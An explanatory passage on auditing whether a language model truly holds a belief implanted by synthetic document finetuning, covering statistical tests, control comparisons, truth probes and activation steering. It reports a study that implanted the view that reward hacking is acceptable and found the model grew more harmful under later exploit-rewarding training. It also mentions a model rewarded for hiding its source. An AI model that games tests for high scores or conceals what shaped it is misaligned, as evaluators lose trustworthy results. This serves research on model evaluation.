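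A few correct answers don't prove much. Suppose a model that believes the explanation gives the matching answer to a new yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, while one that is guessing does so 50 percent of the time. If a model gives $c$ matching answers to eight independent questions, the evidence favours belief over guessing by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{c} \left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{8-c}$$

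If all eight answers match, the factor is about 110, but if only six match, it is 1.4. Rewordings of the same question aren't independent, so the auditor needs to vary the situation as well as the wording.

For comparison, the auditor should also run the same kinds of test on an explanation the model almost certainly learned in its original training, such as why covering a candle puts it out, because models give up true beliefs under pressure too. When Slocum and colleagues showed SDF models search results that contradicted an implanted claim, many abandoned it, but false search results moved the unedited model away from the truth about as much. If a model gives up its explanations of rust and candles equally often, its belief about rust is not unusually shallow. A second comparison is a model that lacks the explanation of rust but has been told to pretend to believe it. If this model passes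 too, the tests can't distinguish belief from role-play.

To read the model's internal states, the auditor could apply a truth probe to statements about the jar, the shed and the crate, and to their negations. The scores for a statement and its negation should add up to roughly 1. The auditor could also use the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to check whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the activations while a model repeated an implanted claim.

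Intervening on the activations would give stronger evidence. The auditor could find the difference between the model's activations for ordinary water and for water without oxygen, then add that difference to the activations while the model answers the question about damp air. If the answer changes to "no", and the same intervention affects the answers about the shed and the crate, the model is probably using one representation of oxygen for all of them.

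Developers shouldn't train the model on the audit questions, because that would make its answers less informative, just as rewarding a model for hiding its source made its belief rate less informative. Even new questions can miss something, as *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found in a study of how implanted beliefs affect later training. The study used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score, is acceptable. The model expressed this belief when answering direct questions, in related tasks and in debates.

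They then trained the model in an environment that rewarded such exploits. Telling a model in its prompt that the exploits were acceptable had prevented it from becoming more harmful in general during this training, so they hoped the implanted belief would do the same. Instead, the SDF model became more harmful than a model that had never seen the documents. In another experiment, though, documents linking reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning shaped what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one.

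The study covers one model and a value judgement rather than a physical mechanism. But a model that passes every test about rust could also have an older association between water and rust that further training strengthens. To check for this, the auditor could finetune the model on ordinary texts about damp and corrosion, then ask it again about the nail in oxygen-free water.
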